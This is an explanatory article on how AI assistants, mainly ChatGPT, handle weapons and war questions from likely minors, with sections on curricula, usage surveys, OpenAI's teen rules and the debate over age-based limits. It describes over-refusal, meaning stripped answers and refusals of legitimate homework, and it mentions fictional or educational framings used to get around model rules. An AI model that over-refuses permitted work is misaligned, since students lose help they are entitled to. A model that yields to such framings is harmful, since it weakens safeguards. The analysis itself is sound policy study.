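# How AI assistants should answer weapons and warfare questions from likely minors

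## What students ask about weapons and war, and what decides the answer

Many people who use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are of school age. Some of them ask about weapons and war, for example how an army won a battle, what a treaty bans, or how a drone works. Most are curious or want help with homework or a debate, but a very few mean harm. An assistant usually has little evidence of a user's intent, and often little evidence of their age, so the companies that run these products have to decide in advance how much to explain to someone who is probably under 18.

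For example, a user mentions a tenth-grade class (students of about 15 or 16 in the United States) and asks how a loitering munition finds its target. This weapon is a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into what it attacks. The user is a *likely minor*, meaning that the available signals suggest, but don't prove, that they are under 18. The only signal here is the mention of a class, which could also have come from a teacher planning a lesson.

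The general answer is short and anyone can look it up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most of these drones stay in the air until a ground operator or onboard sensors pick out a target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models and reported that they are usually advertised as keeping a person in charge, with an operator who watches through a data link, authorises the strike and can call it off. The best-known exception is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for enemy radars and which many writers class as autonomous. A good student would also want to know Bode and Watts's warning that human control over these weapons may be "more nominal than meaningful".

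### Where the questions come from

Ordinary schoolwork leads to questions like this one. Under New York's tenth-grade history standards, which Consider the Source New York reprints for teachers, students compare the technologies of the two world wars and the destruction they caused. The Truman Library offers a lesson plan in which groups research the new technologies of the First World War and present them to the class. Poison gas was one of those technologies, so a fourteen-year-old doing the assignment properly may well type the names of chemical weapons into a chatbot.

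Pupils in England can study warfare in Britain since about the year 500 as an option for their history GCSE, an exam taken at about 16. WJEC Eduqas' *GCSE History* specification lists Viking battle methods, trench fighting, guerrilla tactics, firearms, tanks and aircraft, Britain's development of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and "computerisation and hi-tech weaponry" in today's forces. A pupil revising the last item could reasonably ask how a modern drone picks its target.

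School debating goes further into the machinery. In January and February 2021 American students argued the motion that states ought to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Resolved* (2021), a guide to that motion, sorts weapons by how much a person has to do with each strike:

- With a human *in the loop*, the system needs a person's confirmation before it acts.
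- With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets with nobody overseeing it.

The guide also describes the Harpy, and its reading list includes an article on Israel's self-sacrificing drones, so the association that sets the motion is leading students to the question in the opening case. The guide advises debaters to get "a firm understanding of the technology that does exist". The arguments for a ban include the danger that an enemy hacks the weapon, that it malfunctions, or that machines escalate a crisis faster than leaders can talk, and the difficulty of holding anyone to account for a machine's choice. A student can't defend any of these arguments for long without some idea of what the sensors respond to. A debater who wanted prepared cases could also use the University of Utah's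 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Aff-Neg*.

War is a recurring debate topic. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service compiled a reading list on American arms sales for high-school debaters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Up for Debate* (2019); the runner-up topic that year was nuclear weapons strategy. In March and April 2026, the motion in one format was whether the US military should abide by nonintervention, according to the magazine Rostrum (2026). The National Speech & Debate Association's *National Tournament Topics 2026* (2026) reports that high-school teams at that year's national tournament debated whether the United States is justified in using force to remove authoritarian leaders, and that 2,791 students had voted on the motion.

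Students also meet the subject outside the classroom. In Model United Nations, they play delegates on committees that may debate disarmament. Cadet programmes and hunter-safety courses teach some teenagers to handle real firearms safely under supervision. These courses make it hard to set a simple rule, because a fifteen-year-old on a hunting course has a legitimate reason to ask how to use a weapon, while a history student only needs to know how one works.

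### What an autonomous weapon is

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radio signals. When the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes. So the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

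Most of the legal argument follows from that last point. The laws of war require commanders to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm an attack will do. A commander who can't know the target in advance has to judge every possible strike before switching the weapon on. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict the rest by target, place and duration. A student probably couldn't follow this reasoning, let alone criticize it, if the answer left out the sensors and the target profile.

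The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, as do some loitering munitions and certain defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that only steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, does not. This conflicts with the 2021 debate guide, which presented the Harpy as one of the only autonomous systems then in use in a combat zone. Bode and Watts say it remains unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode. A tenth-grader who asks how many autonomous weapons are in service gets a better answer from an assistant that explains why the counts differ than from one that gives a confident number.

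Students already work with the ICRC's kind of definition. The National Speech & Debate Association's *A Bill to Prohibit the Development and Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the voting list for the national student congress, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a human operator. (A place on the voting list does not mean that students went on to debate it.)

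Diplomats have not settled the question either. On November 21, 2026, after a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. Around 100 countries had wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A student who looks up the subject this winter will find governments still negotiating much the same question that debaters argued in 2021.

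### How many young people use chatbots

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States in March 2026. Its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 67 percent had used an AI chatbot. The share rose with age, from 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds to 71 percent at 13 to 15 and 77 percent at 16 and 17. When the children named the AI they used most, 40 percent chose ChatGPT, far more than chose any other.

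Among children who use any form of AI, including chatbots and search-page summaries, 89 percent use it for fun and 85 percent for schoolwork or homework. Schoolwork is the most common use among teenagers, at 91 percent of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 94 percent of those aged 16 and 17. About one in five child AI users of all ages use it for schoolwork every day.

An earlier Pew Research Center survey, summarized in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025, reposted by HispanicAd), found that 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots and about three in ten do so daily. Both surveys found that most American teenagers use chatbots, but they differ in method and wording (one asked about ever having used a chatbot), so the difference between their figures is poor evidence of growth.

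None of these figures separates out questions about weapons, but the number is presumably large, because so many students do homework this way and warfare is on the syllabus. In the census, only 35 percent of the children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, so a wrong or lopsided answer about the Harpy may well go unchecked into an essay.

### What shapes the answer

The reply the tenth-grader gets depends on the account, any company that has built a product around the model, the model's training, and the filters around the model. The details below are mostly about OpenAI, since ChatGPT is the assistant young people name most.

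**The account's age setting.** Some products have a *teen setting*, a stricter set of rules and filters for accounts that the company believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI announced one, ChatGPT for Teens, on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model, that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. (The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates.) One setting reduces sensitive content, and the teenager cannot turn it off. An account can be given the teen setting based on a stated age or on age prediction, an automated estimate from account and usage signals. But Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, and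 a student who does that has no account history or registered age.

**The developer's instructions.** Many students reach a model through another company's product, such as a tutoring app. That company, the developer, writes standing instructions that the model receives along with the student's question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how its models should rank such instructions, under a scheme called the chain of command. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Some rules are hard, meaning neither a developer nor a user can override them. Others are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else.

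In OpenAI's own examples, a hard safety boundary rules out helping a user make a bomb, but the assistant should generally write a humorous roast if a user asks for one, even though a default discourages abuse. In the loitering-munition case, the developer of a history tutor might tell the model to keep to the syllabus, so the student would get the treaty debate and not much about sensors. The developer of a military-history app might ask for technical depth, but neither developer could authorize instructions for building a weapon.

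**Training on a written specification.** OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. In March 2026 it included a section of Under-18 Principles, which added safeguards for younger users to the rules for everyone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always behave as the document intends. Training can lag behind a new version of the text or teach something the text forbids, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A specification is therefore good evidence of how a company wants its models to answer students, but weaker evidence of how they do.

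Another reason OpenAI gives for writing rules down is that a model can rely only on what appears in the interaction and rarely has the user's full situation or intent. A teacher who hears the tenth-grader's question in person knows the student, the assignment and probably the student's mood that week, while the model has a sentence or two and perhaps some saved history.

A *classifier* is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "violence" or "self-harm". A company can run one on the question before the model answers, and another on the answer before the user reads it. Either can block an exchange that the model would have handled well. For example, a crude classifier may flag words like "munition" and "target" even in a class assignment. But classifiers may also catch a dangerous answer that the model should not have produced, so companies combine these layers of protection, an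 approach OpenAI calls defence in depth.

A student who is refused an answer may not be able to tell whether the age setting, the tutoring company, the model or a filter caused the refusal. The same student may get a full answer an hour later on a parent's account. Single anecdotes about what "the AI" will or won't tell teenagers are therefore hard to interpret unless whoever collected them recorded the product, the account and the date.

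### Refusals and risks

A *refusal* declines the request. An *over-refusal* is a refusal, or an answer needlessly stripped of content, when the request was legitimate and safe to meet. An assistant over-refuses if it tells the tenth-grader it can't discuss weapons, or if it writes three paragraphs on the ethics of war without explaining how the drone finds anything. The second response may be worse for a student, who would recognise a plain refusal and could go to the library, but may not realise what an emptied answer is missing. A *partial answer* avoids this problem by giving the safe part of what the user asked for and saying what it leaves out.

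Weapons questions are awkward because much of the subject is *dual-use information*, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, knowing that some drones home in on radar helps a student explain a campaign, but it also helps a military planner. Dual use alone can't be a reason to refuse, because that standard would also rule out ordinary history lessons. A narrower category is *practical detail*, which is information someone could act on to obtain, build, modify or use a weapon, or to choose a target.

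The usual measure of an answer's danger is *uplift*, which is how much the answer increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could easily get elsewhere. A general account of loitering munitions offers next to no uplift, because Bode and Watts have published one online that anyone can read. Scattered public facts are harder to judge, because an assistant that gathers them, corrects the errors and fits them to one person's circumstances may provide something that no single page does.

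### Five levels of detail

"Questions about weapons" is too broad a category for a policy, so the scale below separates the kinds of answer a student might get. It was created for this reference, and no company or regulator uses it.

| Level | What the answer contains | In the loitering-munition case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | History, law and ethics | Where armies have used these drones, what the Geneva talks are about, who is responsible for a wrongful strike |
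| 2 | Working principles | An operator or onboard sensors pick out the target; some models respond to radar signals |
| 3 | Published specifications and documented tactics | Makers' stated figures for a named model, or how forces used such drones in a past war |
| 4 | Choosing, obtaining or using a weapon | Advice on selecting, getting or operating one |
| 5 | Building or modifying a weapon, or planning an attack | Help with making or converting one, or with an attack |

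The tenth-grader's question is at level 2, and a good answer would draw on level 1 to explain why the method of targeting matters. A debater preparing for a national tournament might need level 3. To argue from real wars, for example, a student would need material like Bode and Watts's case studies of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The history courses and debate guides described above don't call for level 5. The hunting course complicates level 4, which includes both how to carry a rifle safely and how to get one without a parent's knowledge.

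The scale measures how close an answer comes to something a person could do, not how many people the weapon could kill. Working-principles answers about a crossbow and a nerve agent are therefore both level 2, though a company may sensibly stop at a lower level for the nerve agent. The scale also doesn't account for who is asking. Even a level 2 question can be a reason for concern, whatever the person's age, if the conversation contains a *warning sign*, which is something that suggests an intention to hurt someone, such as a grievance joined to a named target.

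Almost everyone in this dispute would allow the tenth-grader level 1 and refuse level 5 to everyone. They disagree about the levels between, and about whether the words "tenth-grade class" should change the answer. Some think an assistant should give every likely minor a stricter answer than it gives an adult, because guarding against a young user who means harm or acts on impulse is worth some interference with homework. OpenAI moved in this direction with its October 2026 weapons limits for teens. Others think the limits should be the same at every age, because any answer that is safe to give an adult is also safe to give a student. A third group thinks the assistant should judge each request by its level of detail, its apparent purpose and any warning signs, and treat the user's likely age as one signal among them.

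## The case for stricter answers to everyone who may be under 18

An assistant can seldom tell why someone is asking about a weapon. A student who plans to hurt somebody can word a question just as a student with an essay due would, and after one refusal will know to drop the grievance and mention a class. An assistant that relies on warning signs will therefore catch only people who reveal their intent. Supporters of stricter answers conclude that a company should decide in advance that its chatbot won't give likely minors practical detail about weapons, whatever reason they offer.

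When OpenAI announced weapons limits for teenagers in October 2026, it said it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). An age-based rule doesn't require recognizing warning signs, but it does require guessing the user's age, and some guesses will be wrong.

### Why age might matter

Adults hide their intentions too, so hidden intent alone doesn't justify a separate rule for minors. Defenders of such a rule have to show that minors are more dangerous with the information or lose less without it, and they argue both.

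The danger argument rests on teenagers' impulsiveness. Psychologists generally find that self-control keeps developing into the twenties, while the appetite for excitement is strongest in the teens. A fifteen-year-old is therefore more likely than a thirty-year-old to act on anger that would soon have passed. If so, delay has some value even when the information is public, because a teenager who has to look elsewhere may calm down before finding it. The argument is weaker for attacks planned over a month, since someone that patient also has time to find the information with a search engine.

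The American Psychological Association takes a similar position on AI products in general. In a statement that OpenAI published with its teen rules, the association encouraged developers "to take a more protective approach for younger users", though it did not mention weapons.

Most minors would lose little if assistants withheld practical detail, because they can't lawfully do much with it. In the United States, a licensed dealer may not sell a rifle to anyone under 18 or a handgun to anyone under 21, so advice on choosing and buying one has fewer legitimate uses for a tenth-grader than for an adult. The schoolwork described earlier, from trench warfare to the debate over autonomous weapons, stays within levels 1 to 3 of the scale, so a company could withhold levels 4 and 5 from likely minors and leave nearly all of it unaffected. The strict view is most plausible when it applies only to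 those two levels, and it gets harder to defend as it extends to lower ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on each assumption. Suppose that one in a million practical weapons questions from likely minors comes from someone who will attempt an attack, and that refusing to answer would prevent the attack in one such case out of ten. Refusing ten million questions would then prevent one attack. If each refusal delays an honest student by a minute, the total delay is about nineteen years, which many people would accept to save a life. But if refusing would prevent the attack in only one case out of ten thousand, because the same facts are easy to find by searching, the delay for each attack prevented is a thousand times longer. The same calculation applies to adults, so it favours a stricter rule for minors only if the impulse argument or the argument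 about lawful use changes the numbers enough.

A fixed rule also has practical merits. A seventeen-year-old can't get around it by falsely claiming to be writing a novel or preparing for a debate tournament. The company can explain it to a parent in a sentence, and an outside tester can check it without first agreeing on what counts as a suspicious question. The drawback is that the rule applies equally to teenagers who are telling the truth about their reasons.

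### OpenAI's teen rules up to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI committed to the general principle before it had published any limit on weapons detail for teenagers. In *Building towards age prediction*, it said that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, and that ChatGPT's response to a 15-year-old "should look different" from its response to an adult.

The Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025, turned this into guidance for the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should:

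- "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals";
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
- treat teenagers like teenagers, which means neither talking down to them nor handling them as if they were adults;
- tell users openly what they can expect from it.

A defender of strict answers can cite the first commitment. The third weighs against strict answers, at least for older teenagers, because it is hard to avoid condescending to a 17-year-old debater when refusing to explain how a drone's sensors work.

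The announcement listed some higher-risk areas in which the model should take extra care, including self-harm, disordered eating, sexualized roleplay, "dangerous activities and substances" and "graphic or explicit content". Weapons were not on the list, though they could fall under dangerous activities. In these areas OpenAI wanted teenagers to get "stronger guardrails, safer alternatives", and encouragement to seek help offline, an approach that suits a conversation about a dangerous stunt better than one about the Geneva talks.

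CDO Magazine reported that the Principles' limits apply even when a user frames a prompt as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational", because people often use such framings to get around a model's rules. It was describing the teen rules in general and did not tie this point to weapons. Still, a history student whose homework question really is historical and educational can't expect the label to help. OpenAI also said that when it is not confident of someone's age, or has incomplete information, it will default to the under-18 experience and offer adults a way to verify their age. The stricter rules therefore cover some adults by design, which is why this view is about everyone who *may* be under 18.

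The Principles govern OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced six safety policies for other developers, such as the makers of a tutoring app. The policies are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and use to classify content. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Developers can use them to filter answers in real time or to review content afterwards.

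None of the six titles mentions weapons. Judging by the titles, a question about buying a gun would come under age-restricted goods and one about making something explosive under dangerous activities, but a question about how a loitering munition finds its target fits none of them. Supporters of stricter answers would draw the line in roughly the same place. The policies are voluntary, though, and OpenAI called them a starting point, not a guarantee of teen safety. It also warned that developers who don't define risks precisely can leave gaps in protection or cause "overly broad filtering". For example, a school history app that defines violence loosely could easily block questions about the Battle of the Somme.

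In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a setting that applied the Principles automatically. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the rollout was worldwide, with the full release in Australia due on September 8. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI this time explicitly listed violence among the higher-risk areas, along with dangerous activities.

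The launch also included rules about homework, but these concern cheating. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, the product can suggest Study Mode, which gives guiding questions and step-by-step help instead of a finished answer. A tenth-grader who asks about loitering munitions might get a question back, such as what a drone would have to detect to find a radar. This could be a good lesson, but if the questions never lead to the sensors, it could be hard to tell apart from an evasive answer.

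OpenAI said it had begun to publish under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These test how models handle difficult sensitive content, including violence and age-restricted goods. Such evaluations can show whether a model withholds what it should, but they are less useful for checking whether it still answers ordinary history questions, unless the test set includes some.

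On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend and minimizing harm. The company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI published the new weapons limits a day later in a separate post.

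### The limits of October 30, 2026

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's existing rules already prohibited help with planning or carrying out violence, and limited help that could lead teenagers to locate or obtain weapons. OpenAI's post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, also restricted practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even with no sign of violent intent. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the limit applies "even when a question appears harmless".

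Other measures in the post apply to adults too, and each has its own trigger:

| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Less practical information about weapons and security systems | Users OpenAI believes are under 18 | The subject alone |
| More conservative answers where information could be misused | Everyone | Warning signs in recent chats |
| No reconstructions of past mass attacks, and no detailed comparisons of the harm they did | Everyone | The subject alone |
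| ChatGPT ends the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly | Everyone | Signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person |

The post draws on all three views in this dispute. Only the weapons limit treats minors differently because of their age. The rule on mass attacks is the same for everybody, and the more conservative answers after warning signs depend on a judgement about the particular conversation. Bot Mutiny quotes a sentence that connects the age rule to the warning signs, in which the company says it is working to extend "those stricter limits" to anyone its system takes to be a minor. A likely minor with a clean history would then get, because of age alone, the answers that an adult gets after saying something alarming.

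This was a change of emphasis. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political, personal or potentially dangerous ways, and that the company works to train ChatGPT "to recognize the difference". For teenagers who ask about weapons, OpenAI now wants a safeguard that works when the model can't tell these apart.

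#### What teenagers may still ask

OpenAI said that ChatGPT will still help teenagers who want to stop violence or calm a conflict, who need support, or who want to reach an adult they trust. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users of any age can ask how mass attacks affected victims and communities and how to spot warning signs. These uses all concern safety or the aftermath, and don't include asking why tanks broke the deadlock on the Western Front or what a radar-seeking drone responds to.

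OpenAI's limit applies to *practical* information that someone could misuse, so it isn't a ban on such questions. On a natural reading, it would allow the tenth-grader's question. Explaining the working principle of a loitering munition, at level 2, gives a teenager nothing to act on. Published specifications and tactics, at level 3, are less certain to be allowed, because a cautious filter could treat a named drone's range as practical. Constantin and Bot Mutiny give the most detailed accounts of the post, and neither reports any rule about homework, so a student would learn where the limit is only by having a question refused.

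The rule on mass attacks could affect schoolwork more directly, because OpenAI applies it "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even when the details are available elsewhere online. ChatGPT is not to reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. A student writing about the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway for a unit on chemical weapons could get an account of the victims, the cult behind the attack and the legal aftermath, but not of how the cult obtained the gas. The student would lose part of the history, though probably not a part that a teacher would miss. Wartime massacres are among the harder cases, because a historian may need to reconstruct and compare them, and it is unclear whether they count as mass attacks.

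#### Whether the limits are in force

OpenAI said that the safeguards would "begin rolling out in the next few weeks" but gave no date for any of them. C-Level's *OpenAI anuncia mais restrições no acesso de adolescentes a informações sobre armas* (2026), a Reuters report published in Portuguese, adds that the company expects to refine them over time. By early December, five weeks later, some of the safeguards may well be active, though a single refusal wouldn't prove it.

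OpenAI had already strengthened its age prediction so that it keeps assessing new signals and can move a user into the teen setting later. Adults placed there by mistake can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and OpenAI is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. Bot Mutiny notes that the company did not say how many users it wrongly places in the teen setting.

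#### Referrals to the police

In the same post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many referrals involved minors. A Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that, may fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI has not committed to particular measures.

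Under the policy it set out in April, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then review them in context.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They alleged that he had spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

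If the accusation is true, some people do tell a chatbot about plans for violence, and a company can act on what they say. This is some evidence that dangerous users don't always hide their purpose. But referrals can only reach people who reveal something, and a student who only asks a neutral question about a weapon would never come up for review. A supporter of strict answers would therefore see referrals as a second safeguard.

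### Film ratings and other companies' rules

OpenAI's limit is unusual because it concerns what someone could do with an answer. Most content rules for young people grew out of concern about what they see. In October 2025, for example, Meta announced that its AI's answers to teenagers would follow the standard for PG-13 films, which is based on how much violence, sex and strong language suits a young audience.

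That standard works poorly for weapons questions. A description of what shrapnel did to soldiers in 1916 may be too gory for a PG-13 film, but it belongs in a serious history lesson and doesn't help a student hurt anyone. Directions for getting a gun without a parent's knowledge could help a student hurt someone, even though they contain no gore. A company that wants to prevent violence therefore needs a separate rule for practical detail.

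Google's early safeguards were closer to a rule about conduct. When it opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in 2023, it said it would keep unsafe content, such as illegal or age-restricted substances, out of its answers to them. The same reasoning applies to weapons, since many are also age-restricted. But a rule about restricted goods mainly covers getting them, while OpenAI's October limit covers practical information about weapons and security systems generally.

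### Keeping minors off general assistants

If a company can't reliably give teenagers safe answers, it could decline to serve them. Anthropic requires users of its consumer assistant, Claude, to be at least 18. But it lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so a teenager may still use Claude through a tutoring app.

Critics of ChatGPT for Teens have given this approach some support. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the institute found failures in five key areas, though OpenAI disputes the findings. A parent who accepts the rating could reasonably ask why a fourteen-year-old should use the product at all. Common Sense Media has also worked to make such products safer. It advised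 OpenAI on the developer policies of March 2026, and one of its executives, Robbie Torney, said the policies would help set "a meaningful safety floor".

Schools have also begun to bar students from using generative AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students and New York City a ban in elementary and middle schools. These restrictions cover every subject, so they aren't evidence of a particular worry about weapons. Districts also have little control over what students type at home.

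OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that keeping teenagers from AI until 18 would be like asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until adulthood, and would leave them less prepared to use an important technology. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and that category could include almost anything except chat for its own sake. Still, the figure fits the independent surveys, in which schoolwork was among the most common uses.

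Excluding minors has another weakness where weapons are concerned, because a sixteen-year-old who gives a false birthdate to an adults-only service gets adult answers unless the company detects it. A company with a teen setting can move users to it when it works out that they are young. An adults-only company can close the account, but the student may then open another on a less careful service.

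### Legal pressure

The legal risks to companies currently favour the strict view. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It published the weapons limits about two weeks after the October suits, and Reuters reported them in the context of growing scrutiny of the risks to young users and of the companies' role in detecting threats. The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the change. But a company could be sued for helping a violent teenager, while refusing a history student will at most bring a complaint, so lawyers have good reason to recommend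 caution even where it does little for safety.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from several kinds of content, including realistic depictions of serious violence or injury and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an act of serious violence against a person. Parliament wrote the act mainly for social media and search engines, but the regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that it also covers some AI chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share generated content. In Australia, codes that the online safety regulator registered in 2025 require the providers of some chatbots to keep high-impact violent material away from children.

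Neither country's wording covers the tenth-grader's question, because explaining that a drone responds to radar signals neither gives instructions for an act of violence nor depicts injury. But British law gives companies a reason to withhold level 5 from minors and, depending on the request, some of level 4. A company that also withholds level 2 is making its own choice, perhaps because a broad filter costs less to run than an accurate one.

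### Cadets, hunters and computing students

The most serious objection to the strict view is that it restricts teenagers who have a lawful reason to want practical detail. The fifteen-year-old on a hunter-safety course has to learn how to carry, unload and store a rifle, and a cadet may have a test on the same things. A sixteen-year-old taking computer science in England learns about common network attacks and how to prevent them, and OpenAI's limit on "security systems" might affect that student if the phrase covers firewalls as well as burglar alarms. The October limit applies to these students even though none of them shows any sign of violent intent.

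A supporter of strict answers can reply that the rule removes only one source of information. The hunter has an instructor, a handbook and usually a parent, and the cadet has an officer. These adults can see who is holding the rifle and correct a mistake before it hurts someone. They may also notice if a student seems angry or withdrawn. On this view, a teenager should learn practical weapons skills in person from an adult, and an assistant does the student no disservice by saying so and pointing to the course handbook. This also fits OpenAI's commitment to encourage trusted offline support.

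The reply is stronger if the company allows safety information through. Advice on storing a gun out of a younger brother's reach is practical but hard to misuse, and a teenager may need it today. OpenAI's wording leaves room for this, because it restricts practical information "that could be misused". A partial answer would also help. The assistant could explain safe carrying and storage, say plainly that it doesn't advise under-18s on choosing or using a firearm, and direct the student to the instructor. A company could also let a parent with a linked account lift part of the limit for a child on a recognized course, although this would rely on the parent's judgement and on the account really belonging to a parent.

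The reply is much less convincing for the computing student. People learn much of computer security alone, often from online exercises that teach the attack together with the defence. Many schools have no teacher who knows the subject well, so telling the student to ask a trusted adult may not help. A student who can't discuss how an attack works will struggle to explain how to stop it. If "security systems" includes computer security, the strict view needs either a narrower rule for that subject or an argument that the student's loss is justified. The argument about young people and impulse may not be enough, because it was mostly about guns.

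## The case for the same limits at every age

The computing student has no such problem if an assistant applies the same limits to everyone. On this view, the danger lies in the information, regardless of the reader's age. A chatbot should therefore explain a network attack to both a 15-year-old stranger and a 30-year-old stranger, or to neither, because the company knows almost nothing about the older one except that they are probably an adult.

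Age can still affect how the assistant writes. A fifteen-year-old who asks about loitering munitions may need a sentence explaining radar, which a weapons engineer would find tedious, but both should learn that some of these drones respond to radar signals. The first answer to the student may well be shorter. If the student asks a follow-up question and still can't get a fact that the engineer got, the company has changed the substance of the answers as well as the style.

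A company that applies the same limits at every age doesn't need to guess a user's age before its assistant answers a question about weapons. If the company wrongly puts a teacher's account in the teen setting, the teacher still gets the same answers about weapons. The company would probably still need to estimate ages for other purposes, such as restricting sexual content.

### Librarians' rules on age

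The American Library Association has held a similar view since 1972. Its policy statement *Access to Library Resources and Services for Minors*, last amended in May 2025, opposes "any efforts to restrict access based on age". Under this policy, a library shouldn't limit what minors may borrow, or comment on whether a book suits them "based on assumed age or maturity". Only parents and guardians should restrict a child's reading, and only for their own children. The association allows reasonable exceptions for minors' safety or the library's financial liability, but its examples are things like multipurpose rooms and expensive equipment, not the contents of a book.

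"Assumed age" is close to this report's term "likely minor." A librarian following the policy could not apply a rule like OpenAI's October limit.

A library chooses its books before anyone borrows them. If it doesn't own a bomb-making manual, nobody can borrow one there, and it can lend everything it does own on equal terms. A chatbot, by contrast, composes a new answer each time and can fit it to one person's circumstances. A company that wants to treat its users equally, as a library does its readers, therefore needs a rule about what the chatbot will write for anyone.

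Selection can also take age into account. The American Library Association's *Access to Resources and Services in the School Library* gives school librarians a continuing role in choosing and removing materials, and the association accepts "developmentally appropriate collections" in its statement on minors. The makers of a tutoring app for twelve-year-olds could reasonably say they are also selecting material to suit their users' age.

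The association's principles are professional ethics, and they don't bind OpenAI or any other company. The association also stops short of claiming that minors have all the rights of adults. In its guidance on internet filters, summarized in the American Library Association's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, it says that minors have First Amendment rights "to a lesser degree". (The First Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech.)

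### Children's right to information

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, covers everyone under 18. Every UN member state has joined it except the United States, which signed but never ratified it. Article 13 gives children the "freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. It could therefore restrict information to prevent an attack, but not just because war seems an unsuitable subject for teenagers.

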